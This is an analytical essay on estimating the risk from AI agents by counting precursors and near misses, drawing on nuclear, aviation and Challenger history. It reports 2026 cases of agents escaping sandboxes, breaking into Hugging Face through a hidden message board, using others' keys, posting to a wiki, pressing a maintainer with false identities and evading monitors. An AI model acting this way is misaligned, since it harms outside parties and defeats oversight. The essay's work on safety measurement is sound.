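In the spring, AI agents took over a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective later found roughly 17,000 posts there, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). They published their findings on 4 September, and OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode.

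Reuters found that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki. The company's explanation, according to The Business Times, was that the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour OpenAI had already reported. That resemblance is a sensible reason for a company deciding whether the public would learn anything new, but in a precursor programme it would be a reason to count the event, because repeated events raise the estimated rate.

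In June, an agent gained access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. TechRadar lists this among cases that arose in training or evaluation, and reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach. The notice therefore came between late August and late September, well after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI may have known about the breach earlier, but we can't tell from the date of the notice.

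The break-in at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, published its own investigation in August. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

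Reuters reported that the break-in happened "during training", while METR says it happened in an evaluation. Both may be partly right, since OpenAI's researchers reportedly attributed the behaviour to training that had rewarded it. METR investigated the agents' behaviour directly, so "evaluation" seems the better label for the break-in itself.

| | Wiki, spring | Exposed keys, 15 May | Medicare portal, June | Hugging Face, 11–13 July |
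|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Unclear | Internal model | Training or evaluation | Evaluation |
| What failed | Limits on writing to outside sites | Limits on using other people's keys | Limits on reaching outside systems | Isolation from the internet, separation between agents, and monitoring |
| What limited the harm | Hardly anyone used the site | The figures stayed out of reach | Unclear | Apparently none of OpenAI's safeguards |
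| When OpenAI knew | Before the episode became public in September | 25 May | At most 84 days later | 20 July |

The third row contains almost nothing an engineer would call a barrier. By chance, the wiki was nearly abandoned and the working key did not unlock the figures. If analysts recorded these coincidences as barriers that held, they would lower the estimated failure rates of safeguards that had done nothing.

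The failure to keep agents separate may have been the most important one at Hugging Face. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a way out of its sandbox. If they are isolated, about one agent will get out on average. If they can share what they learn, there is a 70% chance that at least one finds a way out, and then all 1,200 can use it. A tree that treats the agents as separate trials would not account for this shared escape.

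OpenAI had seen agents share information before. In April 2026, a group of agents had to complete a workbook together using only local files. They couldn't open each other's files, so one uploaded the workbook to a public website and sent the others a link. OpenAI repaired a fault in the file system that had encouraged this. In another of the six cases it disclosed, agents in separate training runs left notes for each other in an internal software repository. According to Mediafax, OpenAI warned that such communication could undermine the assumption that training and evaluation examples are independent.

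### Would the earlier events have raised the estimate?

A rough calculation for the end of June 2026 suggests that they would have. It uses four events: the wiki, the exposed keys, the April workbook and an October 2025 test in which a model uploaded a file to the internet in order to cite it. In each, an agent used the open internet in a way nobody had asked for. The priors are invented and assume one such event a year, Gamma(1, 12 months), and a 5% chance that an event becomes a break-in, Beta(1, 19).

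| Events counted, October 2025 to June 2026 | Events per month | Chance that one becomes a break-in | Expected time between break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet (the prior) | 0.083 | 5% | 20 years |
| Four, none of them a break-in | 0.238 | 4.2% | 8.4 years |
| Four, with the exposed keys as a break-in | 0.238 | 8.3% | 4.2 years |
| Five, with the keys and the Medicare portal as break-ins | 0.286 | 12% | 2.4 years |

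Even if none of the four events counts as a break-in, the expected frequency of break-ins more than doubles. Using a stranger's key to read descriptive data is a borderline case, and counting it as a break-in doubles the estimate again, so the classification matters as much as the events themselves.

None of these estimates predicted the July break-in. At one break-in every 4.2 years, the chance of one in any given month is about 2%. Checking how agents were reaching the internet would have been a reasonable response at the time and might have prevented the break-in.

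This calculation relies partly on hindsight. An analyst in April could easily have classed the two uploads as cheating or careless data handling, and so put them in a different tree from break-ins. The calculation also assumes that OpenAI had noticed all four events by the end of June. It had found the use of the exposed keys by then. But its framework describes the six published cases as behaviour observed in the previous six months, and the earliest case happened in October 2025, so OpenAI may not have noticed the first upload until at least five months after it happened. The Medicare row is pure hindsight unless OpenAI knew about that breach long before it told Australia.

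The wiki is also hard to count, because it could be one event or 17,000. Counting it as one is more sensible, since the posts probably shared a cause and counting each one would swamp everything else. But a count of one leaves out the fact that the activity went on for thousands of posts before it ended, which is evidence about how well the monitoring worked.

The weakness in the network limits was visible at the time. OpenAI officials knew that agents had been writing to an outside site, and the company knew that some of its training allowed live internet access. Both facts would have justified a higher estimate for whichever accident the analyst was considering.

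### Ten runs out of 122

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, gave agents a cybersecurity challenge. Agents took 19 unauthorised actions in the real world across 10 of the 122 runs, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found that no harm had resulted.

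Ten in 122 is 8.2%, with a 95% range of roughly 4% to 15% if the runs were independent. It would be a mistake to apply this rate from one test to agents in ordinary use. AISI left the internet open and switched off some of the developers' safeguards to see the most the agents could do. The agents were also not ordinary products, and the task was a hacking exercise, which most customers don't ask for help with.

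To turn the test result into a deployment rate, an analyst would need at least two more numbers:

deployment rate = share of tasks like the test × 8.2% × share of attempts that the missing safeguards would let through.

If one task in 10,000 resembled the test and the safeguards let through one attempt in ten, there would be about 0.8 unauthorised actions per million tasks. Both inputs are guesses. If each could be ten times too high or too low, the rate could be anywhere from 0.008 to 82 per million, so the test provides almost no information about the deployment rate.

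A second figure shows how much the setting matters. Lebanon24, summarising an article sponsored by a security vendor, reports that one AI laboratory disclosed six incidents in 141,006 evaluations. That is about 4 per 100,000, or roughly 1/1,900 of the AISI rate. We can't infer from this gap whose agents are safer, because many of the laboratory's evaluations may have given agents no opportunity to reach anyone outside.

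The AISI test is more useful as evidence about barriers. In the open-source case, the last barrier was a maintainer who had no part in the test. Nobody can estimate how often such outsiders would fail to stop an agent, and a developer that relied on them couldn't test, maintain or repair that barrier. AISI has since described further layers of network isolation, real-time monitoring and safer test design, and acknowledges that no single layer is sufficient.

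### Can analysts build a tree without a model of the system?

The main objection to using precursor methods on AI is that nobody has a validated model of the system. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), based on a workshop with 22 experts, explains that probabilistic risk assessment assumes engineers can broadly identify a system's failure modes in advance. But the most capable AI systems have general abilities and work in open-ended settings, their decisions are hard to trace, and they can fail in ways that hide the error.

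The NRC's early models were also too crude to fit many of the events that analysts wanted to score. But reactor engineers at least knew what each part was for, and the parts didn't search for ways around safety barriers. Under the US practices, operators should expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations, so a sandbox may not have one fixed failure probability. If each possible way out has an independent 1% chance of working, an agent that tries 100 of them will escape about 63% of the time. A more persistent model can therefore make a barrier less effective even if the barrier hasn't changed.

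**Coarse event trees.** One reply is to stop trying to list every failure mode. A tree can ask a few questions that apply to any unauthorised action:

1. Does a safeguard stop the action before it takes effect?
2. If not, does the action reach an outside party?
3. If it does, does it cause serious harm?

The tree applies no matter how the agent got out, so analysts can place all the events at OpenAI and AISI in it. But each branch averages over very different events. Uploading a spreadsheet and attacking a company would both count as failures of the first safeguard, and an engineer couldn't tell from the average what to fix.

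Public reports also can't be used to estimate how often unauthorised actions reach an outside party, because companies mostly disclose actions that succeeded. TechRadar counts roughly 30 disclosed cases at four AI companies from July to October 2026, about half of which reached an outside party. If safeguards had blocked another 970 attempts that went undisclosed, the true share would be 1.5%. Under the US practices, operators should preserve records of rejected actions where an investigation needs them, but estimating risk would require a count of rejected actions even when nothing else went wrong.

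Engineers can also find many failure modes in advance by looking for them methodically. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis to an agent doing research inside an AI company. The analyst lists every command that one part of the system gives another, such as "shut down the agent", and asks whether harm could follow if that command is missing, wrong, badly timed, or applied for too long or too short a time.

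Mylius's analysis, published in September 2025, starts from a threat model whose hazards include an agent creating unauthorised communication channels. It then identifies the dangers that an agent might store information in files so that the information survives a memory reset, and that staff might delay a shutdown. Within a year, OpenAI's agents had left notes for each other in a software repository and written instructions to their own successors.

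This is good evidence that analysts can list failures in advance, but weaker evidence that their lists are complete, because a phrase as broad as "unauthorised communication channels" will match many later events. The method also produces no probabilities, so an analyst in 2025 could have known that such channels were possible without knowing whether to expect them once a decade or once a week.

Listing precursors works better for narrower systems. *Toward Machine Risk Perception* (Wen, 2026) sorts 126 events involving humanoid robots working alongside people into twelve types of accident, such as falling onto someone or dropping a tool. The events contained 241 precursors in six groups. In about 73% of accidents, two or more precursors overlapped within 0.5 to 1.5 seconds.

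Wen estimates accident probability with a formula that rises steeply as different kinds of precursor occur together:

P = (1 − e^(−cq)) / (1 + e^(−a(m − b))).

Here m is the number of distinct kinds of precursor, q is how often they occur within a time window, and a, b and c are settings. With three distinct kinds, the estimate is about 80%, but this is not a measured accident rate. The study classed a deviation as a precursor only if it came before a hazard, so the data can't show how often a robot slips and recovers. The same gap would appear in any collection of AI incidents that leaves out the occasions when nothing happened.

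Wisakanto and colleagues adapted probabilistic risk assessment to AI by organising the search for risks around four aspects of a system: its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, the tools and access it has, and the areas of life it could affect. Assessors trace paths forward from the system to possible harms, and backward from the harms to what would make them possible. They then assign each risk to a band instead of a failure rate, and record their assumptions and doubts.

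This is a sensible way to look for scenarios that nobody has seen yet. Jackson and colleagues call it robust and defensible, though Wisakanto is one of their co-authors and the bands rest on the assessors' judgement instead of failure data. It is harder to use for tracking a safety margin, because analysts can't update a band by adding counts. If a risk is "moderate" and three more precursors occur, the assessors have to judge whether it is still moderate. They could attach a range of probabilities to each band and update those ranges, but they would have to justify the ranges as they would any other prior.

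Jackson and colleagues compare two ways to quantify AI risks. One estimates the probability and severity of selected scenarios, and the other uses Bayesian networks to set risk thresholds. Analysts can update these networks with test results, testers' attempts to defeat the safeguards, and observed incidents. But experts struggle to supply well-calibrated probabilities, and large networks are hard to compute.

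The workshop paper treats validating and updating these models as an open problem, and its agenda includes measuring a model's quality and tracking its assumptions. Tracking assumptions may be the most useful of these for now, because it doesn't require knowing a failure probability. Before a test, a developer could write down that agents can't reach the internet, that they can't communicate with each other, and that their summaries are an honest record of their work. The April workbook upload contradicted the first assumption. In that incident, agents also found their own way to share files, which should have cast doubt on the second. A developer that kept such a list would have had a reason to stop trusting its event tree three months before the break-in at Hugging Face.

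## Can precursor counts be trusted?

A precursor affects a risk estimate only if someone notices it and records it. The number of events on record is therefore the product of four quantities:

observed count = true rate × exposure × chance of detection × chance of reporting.

The last term is the chance that somebody reports an event once they have detected it. Analysts want to know the true rate but usually see only the count. In this invented example, each row is one month at a company that runs AI agents:

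| What changed | Unauthorised attempts per million tasks | Tasks | Share detected | Share of those reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 10 million | 40% | 25% | 20 |
| Better agents, better monitor | 15 | 10 million | 80% | 25% | 30 |
| Worse agents, worse monitor | 40 | 10 million | 10% | 25% | 10 |
| Three times as many tasks | 20 | 30 million | 40% | 25% | 60 |
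| Staff begin to fear blame | 20 | 10 million | 40% | 10% | 8 |

In the second row, the agents make 25% fewer attempts per task, but reports rise by 50%. In the third row, they make twice as many attempts per task, but reports fall by 50%.

A company at least knows its own exposure, and it can estimate the chance of detection by planting known cases or comparing two independently compiled lists of events. Suppose the monitor flags 60 attempts in a month, staff report 20 that they came across in their own work, and 12 are on both lists. The monitor caught 12 of the 20 that staff found, or 60%, so its 60 flags suggest there were about 100 attempts. The true number is probably higher, because both lists tend to include blatant attempts and miss subtle ones.

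Organisations can fail to notice incidents that affect them. Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during tests, and two of the three said they had not previously noticed, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. Closer searching also finds more incidents. CTech's *OpenAI uncovers more rogue AI incidents as scrutiny of frontier models intensifies* reports that OpenAI's review of the Hugging Face break-in turned up further cases. The same news prompted Anthropic to review its own tests, which revealed the three break-ins, according to Digital Trends' *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI were caught breaking the rules again*. Some of the rise in disclosed incidents that summer therefore came from increased searching, and the public can't tell how much.

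Unlike a pump or a valve, an AI model may change its behaviour when it detects a test or a monitor. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) warns that compliance under one form of oversight may not carry over to another.

### Tens of thousands of incidents, out of how many?

In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had taken problematic steps, such as escaping sandboxes, hijacking websites and trying to get round monitors. The figure comes from unnamed sources quoted in *Scoop*, an article for the news site Axios (Mills, 2026).

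Mills takes the number as a sign that the problem is orders of magnitude more complex than the public knew. The number can't support that conclusion without a denominator. Her article gives only a rough one, saying that the companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. If there were 30,000 incidents, the rate would be 10% in 300,000 runs and 1% in three million. Some of the incidents happened in real use, so they don't belong in a rate per test run.

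The total includes failed attempts as well as successful ones, and some of the tests were designed to provoke misbehaviour. Mills gives the example of Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model that tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs in one set of tests, where the task was impossible to complete without escaping. A developer that ran twice as many of these tests would expect twice as many incidents, though it would probably be the more careful developer.

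By contrast, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases. The gap is partly because many of the incidents Mills describes are not yet public, and partly because the definitions differ. METR includes only cases in which an agent took steps clearly against the user's intention, while Mills's sources counted anything that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The larger number would become useful for estimating risk if the companies published how many runs of each type they had carried out and how many barriers each attempt got through.

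### What incident databases measure

Public databases have the same problem, and they also depend on what journalists choose to cover. The AI Incident Database, a research project, had collected 1,140 incidents when Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* compared it with a mostly automated tracker run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The OECD's tracker was adding about 330 reports a month, enough to exceed 1,140 in less than four months. One reason is that it includes a broader range of material. In one case, an AI system classified a news article about the growing threat of AI-assisted cyberattacks as an "AI Hazard" for the tracker, although the article described no particular attack.

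Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, argue that no database of this kind can measure risk by itself. An increase in reports could mean more harm per use, more use or more media attention, and the database can't distinguish between them. Public health agencies faced similar uncertainty during the COVID-19 pandemic and still had to act, so they classified the state of the outbreak instead of waiting for exact figures. Abraham and colleagues propose six phases for each type of AI incident:

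| Phase | Meaning |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded an incident, which may only mean that nobody detected one |
| Rare occurrence | Incidents are sporadic and uncommon for the amount of use |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incidents grow faster than use |
| Endemic, unmitigated | The rate has settled at a high level |
| Endemic, mitigated | Incidents continue, at a lower rate and with less severe harm |
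| Rare, mitigated | Controls work, and incidents are infrequent and mild |

Abraham and colleagues tested the idea on self-driving cars because California's records give something close to a true count of collisions. Companies that test driverless cars there must report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. The researchers compared the monthly number of collision reports with the monthly number of incidents in the AI Incident Database and found a correlation of only 0.12. Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for slow reporting raised the correlation to at most 0.20, which was not statistically significant. When they assigned phases to each series separately, the phases matched in 15% of months, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

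Small numbers explain some of the low correlation, since the database had at most four incidents in any month. But if it held a random tenth of the collisions, and collisions averaged eight a month with a standard deviation of five, the correlation would be about 0.5, well above the observed value. The database therefore seems to be unrepresentative as well as small. Some of the mismatch may arise because it also includes a few incidents from outside California.

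The phase labels can be as misleading as the counts. Abraham and colleagues' rules put self-driving cars in "rapid expansion" in February 2025. By their definition, this phase requires incidents to grow faster than use, but their mileage data ended in November 2024. Incidents per mile appeared to fall over the four years with mileage data, and Abraham and colleagues conclude that growing deployment, not growing risk, explains the number of incidents. They may be right, but if there were no real change, a trend this strong would still arise by chance about 27% of the time, so the data don't establish that the cars became safer.

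Their remedy is to have a panel of experts interpret the data using their knowledge of the industry. To demonstrate this, the researchers read the incident reports and picked out three turning points, including when the robotaxi company Cruise arrived in California and when it left. This is a sensible use of a database, but they already knew the industry's history, so the demonstration is no better a test than the reconstructions of Bhopal and Texas City. They also assumed that developers rarely make their cars more dangerous, because doing so would cost them money. Waymo's August 2025 release is a counterexample, since its cars drove past stopped school buses afterward.

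### Incidents that investors never read about

Company filings are an even worse source of precursors. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) matched 307 of 1,389 incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated 2019 to 2026, to 21 companies listed in the United States. They then searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports to the US Securities and Exchange Commission for the 12 months after each incident.

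| Strongest disclosure found | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a legal consequence, such as a lawsuit | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about the same technology or type of harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Only seven of the 307 incidents, or 2.3%, were identifiable. To check that their searches had not missed any, Chincholikar and Chawla read every relevant filing for 40 of the other incidents and found no further disclosures. By the usual calculation, the searches missed disclosures for at most about 7% of the other 300 incidents, but that could still be 21 incidents, three times as many as they found.

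The companies may have acted legally, because they have to disclose only what a reasonable investor would consider important, and most of these incidents had little effect on their finances. The incidents they did disclose mostly involved large losses or legal action, such as the roughly $304 million impact that the property company Zillow reported. A filing is therefore likely only after an incident has become expensive, which is too late for it to serve as a precursor. The study also leaves out 243 incidents involving private companies, which would include OpenAI.

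*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) covers more than 30,000 filings and finds that the share of companies mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024. This tenfold increase may only reflect lawyers adding a paragraph on the subject, so using mentions to measure danger could overstate how much the danger grew.

### What developers have to report

Under European law, developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets the deadlines. A developer must file its first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.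 It must then update the report at least every four weeks and submit a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that following the Code is optional because a developer can show compliance with the law by other means. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) covers a separate reporting duty for AI systems the law classes as high-risk.

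The Code defines a near miss as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Near misses appear in its reporting rules only as background to a serious incident, when the developer's monitoring has found a pattern connected to that incident, so a developer with 500 near misses and no serious incident has nothing to report.

California's SB 53, which covers the most capable AI models and took effect in January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Most of the law's definition requires actual harm, such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model. One part comes closer to requiring reports of precursors than anything else in either set of rules. It covers a model that deceives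 its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

| Event | EU Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| A developer loses control of a model and someone dies | Report within 10 days | Report within 15 days |
| Agents break into an outside company, and nobody is hurt | Report within 5 days if the breach is serious | Probably no report |
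| In ordinary use, a model deceives its developer to avoid monitoring, without doing harm | No report | Report within 15 days, if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe |
| The monitor misses an attempted login and the sandbox blocks it | No report | Usually no report |
| Staff find that a monitor has been offline for a week | No report | No report |

The last two rows list the kind of event the NRC's precursor programme depends on, but reporting such events remains almost entirely voluntary for AI. Incident reports filed later may not make up for the missing precursor reports. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains the Commission's reasoning that the early signs of a serious incident are scattered and easily overwritten by the time a company learns of it. A company that starts collecting logs after the accident may find that the useful ones no longer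 exist.

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same high ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's. The accident at Three Mile Island similarly followed a near miss at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant run by a different operator.

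The US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send reports to NASA, which removes their names and has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, but this doesn't cover crimes or accidents. People have filed more than two million reports.

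Confidentiality makes people more likely to report an event, but how much more likely is unknown and varies by type of event. NASA therefore warns users not to estimate how common a problem is from the number of reports. The reports are valuable mainly because they explain how things go wrong, often in the words of someone who was there. If AI companies set up a similar system, a rise in reports in its first years would probably be a good sign.

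Some pieces of such a system exist. The non-profit MITRE runs a site where companies can confidentially share AI incidents, according to Anti-Corruption Report, but the examples given are malicious acts by people, such as tampering with a model. Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* defines incidents to include events that could have caused harm but did not. Abraham and colleagues suggest protecting companies from liability when they disclose near misses. Anonymity would be harder to provide than in aviation, because only a few companies build the most capable agents and the details of an incident could easily identify one of them.

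### Do minor events predict major ones?

Even a perfect count of minor events would be of little use if those events had little to do with major ones. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), Herbert Heinrich of the Travelers Insurance Company claimed that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. Many safety managers took this to mean that preventing minor accidents would prevent major ones in proportion.

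Nobody can check Heinrich's ratio, because the records behind it have not survived. In *Heinrich Revisited* (2002), the safety engineer Fred Manuele compared the editions of Heinrich's book and found that Heinrich had changed his description of the ratio without explaining why. In 1969 Frank Bird used about 1.75 million accident reports and a set of interviews to arrive at a ratio of one serious injury to ten minor injuries and 600 near misses.

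The ratio also changes over time. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, recorded injuries and illnesses in private industry fell 36% between 2006 and 2019, from 4.4 to 2.8 per 100 full-time workers. Deaths at work fell only 17%, from 4.2 to 3.5 per 100,000. Reporting could explain part of the difference, since an employer can leave a sprained wrist out of the records much more easily than a death.

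Managers can misjudge safety by tracking the wrong minor events, as BP did before the 2005 explosion at its Texas City refinery. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, found that BP had mistaken falling rates of personal injury for evidence that its refineries were safe. Most personal injuries come from slips, falls and handling tools, and preventing them does nothing to stop a tower from overfilling, as one did at Texas City.

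An invented example shows how the same mistake could happen with AI agents. In a year, a company records 900 cases of an agent editing a file it was told to leave alone, none of which could lead to a break-in. It also records 100 attempts to log in to outside systems, two of which succeed. That is 500 minor events for every break-in. The company then retrains its agents and prevents 800 of the file edits. Minor events fall by 80%, to 100 for every break-in, but the company still has two break-ins a year.

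Less severe accidents can still be informative about fatal ones when both involve the same hazard. In *Exploring the relationship between major hazard, fatal and non-fatal accidents through outcomes and causes*, Bellamy (2015) analysed more than 20,000 serious workplace accidents in the Netherlands by type of hazard. The ratio of deaths to injuries varied widely between hazards, but within one hazard, such as falls from a roof, the less severe accidents gave useful information about the causes of the fatal ones. This fits an event tree, where a precursor is informative about accidents further along the same path, although analysts still need to know how often the remaining barriers fail.

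### How people misread a near miss

People can also draw the wrong conclusion from a near miss when they know all the facts. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA staff and contractors to rate the manager of a space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure only by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the one whose mission failed.

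In a second set of experiments, participants had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover through a storm, with a stated 40% chance that its wheels would fail. Those who were told that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more likely to take the risk than those who were not.

That could be reasonable if the earlier storms were good evidence that the wheels were stronger than expected. Suppose the 40% estimate counted as much as a record of four failures in ten storms. Three more storms without a failure would lower it only to 4/13, or 31%, which is still a very high chance of losing the rover. Dillon and Tinsley considered this explanation and concluded that people felt safer without necessarily believing that failure had become less likely.

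How someone describes a near miss affects how people respond to it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) reports experiments about hurricanes and deep-water drilling. People took more risks after a near miss if they saw it as a disaster that did not happen, and more precautions if they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. An incident report that reads "the sandbox blocked the login, no harm done" encourages risk-taking. A company could encourage precaution by adding that the monitor had failed and giving the chance that the sandbox would have failed too.

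An organisation can make this mistake repeatedly over several years. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between sections of the space shuttle's booster rockets, and the design did not allow hot gas to damage them. On the second shuttle flight, in 1981, gas eroded one. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes how engineers and managers at NASA and its contractor, Morton Thiokol, investigated the damage, found reasons to think the joint would still hold, and classed the risk as acceptable. More damage followed on later flights, and each time the engineers and managers extended what they considered normal. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. She argues that it happened through ordinary engineering reviews, by people who were mostly following the rules.

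One of their reasons was a supposed safety margin. Gas had eroded one ring to a depth of one third of its cross-section's radius. In a test, a ring failed only when cut a full radius deep, so NASA claimed a safety factor of three. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, objected that the rings were not designed to erode at all. The erosion was evidence that the engineers did not understand the joint, so they had no basis for calculating a safety margin from how deep the erosion went.

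OpenAI said it did not disclose what its agents did on the German wiki because it resembled behaviour already reported, an explanation that has some of the same logic. A company that treats familiarity as a reason for less concern is likely to accept such behaviour eventually, though it would be unfair to conclude that OpenAI had already done so.

On the evening before Challenger's last launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting because freezing weather was forecast. They suspected that cold stopped the rings from sealing but could not prove it. Thiokol's managers overruled them after NASA's managers challenged the recommendation. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts.

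The commission found that the discussion had compared the temperatures only of flights with damaged rings. Damage had occurred on both cold and warm days, so temperature seemed to matter little. The flights without damage, which the comparison left out, tell a different story:

| Temperature of the joints at launch | Flights with damage | Flights without damage |
|---|---|---|
| Below 65°F (18°C) | 4 | 0 |
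| 65°F or above | 3 | 16 |

If temperature made no difference, there would be about a 0.4% chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage. This slightly overstates the evidence, because analysts chose the 65°F dividing line after seeing the data. Still, NASA and Thiokol already had the records they needed to see the pattern. An AI company that keeps detailed logs only of the runs in which its agents misbehaved could not make this comparison.

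## What should happen when the estimate worsens?

A company can decide in advance at what estimate it will investigate, restrict or pause an AI system, and what evidence it will require before resuming use. If it waits until the estimate has worsened, the people making the decision will already know how much a pause would cost them that week.

Thresholds of this kind are now standard advice, though the hard part is deciding how much risk is unacceptable. In *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) tell developers to set limits on acceptable risk and check them before each major stage of development. They cite NIST's advice to stop development and deployment when a risk is unacceptable, until the developer can manage it. All three company policies compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety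 Policies* include conditions for halting development.

### When is a pause worth its cost?

In the example of an agent behind a monitor, a sandbox and a human reviewer, one bad month raised the expected number of harmful events from 0.02 to 0.094 a month. Suppose the agent's work is worth $100,000 a month and a harmful event costs $2 million. Running the agent is worthwhile only if:

expected harmful events per month × $2 million < $100,000.

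The threshold is therefore 0.05 harmful events a month, and the company could have calculated it before the agent started work. The bad month raised the expected loss from $40,000 to $187,500.

Instead of pausing the agent, the company could limit it to safer tasks. Suppose these tasks provide 70% of the agent's value but only 30% of its unauthorised attempts. Limiting the agent to them would then preserve most of its value while removing most of the attempts. The company could also repair the monitor and the sandbox, returning them to their original failure rates of 5% and 10%.

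| Response | Value per month | Expected loss per month | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | $100,000 | $187,500 | −$87,500 |
| Restrict the agent to safer tasks | $70,000 | $56,250 | +$13,750 |
| Pause | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Carry on after the repair | $100,000 | $42,900 | +$57,100 |

Restricting the agent is better than pausing it here, but not if a harmful event costs $3 million, because the restricted agent would then lose more than it earned. The last row shows that most of the benefit of a pause comes from giving engineers time for a repair, since a repair lowers the risk in every later month and a pause alone only postpones the harm.

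These figures use the mean of the estimate, which is the right choice for minimising expected cost. A more cautious company might use the 95% upper bound. After the bad month, that bound is about 0.31 harmful events a month, so the expected loss would be about $620,000 and even the restricted agent would fail the test. But the upper bound was already above 0.08 before the bad month, so this company would never have given the agent its full range of work.

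The upper bound is high mostly because few attempts have reached the last barriers. The company could test the reviewer with planted cases. If the reviewer missed 4 of 28, the mean would stay at 0.094. The upper bound would fall only to about 0.24, because the other barriers' failure rates are uncertain too.

A rule based only on the upper bound would stop almost any new system. The mean has the opposite weakness, since it depends on guessed priors and assumes that the barriers fail independently. Using both gives a graded response:

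| Estimate | Response |
|---|---|
| Mean and upper bound below 0.05 | Carry on |
| Mean below 0.05, upper bound above it | Test the weakest barriers, and don't expand the agent's use |
| Mean above 0.05 | Restrict the agent, or pause it if restriction is not enough |

If a harmful event could kill people or hurt outsiders who never agreed to the risk, the upper bound deserves more weight.

The company also needs a rule for restarting a paused agent. While paused, it produces no new operating data, so the evidence has to come from tests. By the rule of three, the repaired monitor would have to catch 60 planted attempts in a row to show that it misses no more than 5%. The limit for restarting should also be lower than the limit for pausing, perhaps 0.03 instead of 0.05. Otherwise, small random changes in the estimate could stop and restart the agent every month.

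### Measuring whether an assumption is still true

An overall estimate can stay low even when one of its assumptions is false. Safety engineers set out these assumptions in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. If the system or its context changes, the argument may no longer hold.

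UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, addresses this with safety performance indicators. Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon University engineer who led the writing of the standard, describes such an indicator as a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false, even if nobody has been hurt. An ordinary performance indicator, such as the share of tasks an agent completes, isn't tied to a claim in the safety case.

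The company in the example might use these indicators:

| Claim in the safety case | Measurement | The claim is false if |
|---|---|---|
| The sandbox has no route to the internet | Connections to outside addresses | There is even one |
| The monitor checks every run | Runs with no monitoring record | There is even one |
| The monitor misses at most 5% of attempts | Misses found in the sandbox's log | A sequential test raises an alarm |
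| Reviewers read what they approve | Planted dangerous actions that reviewers approve | The rate is clearly above 20% |

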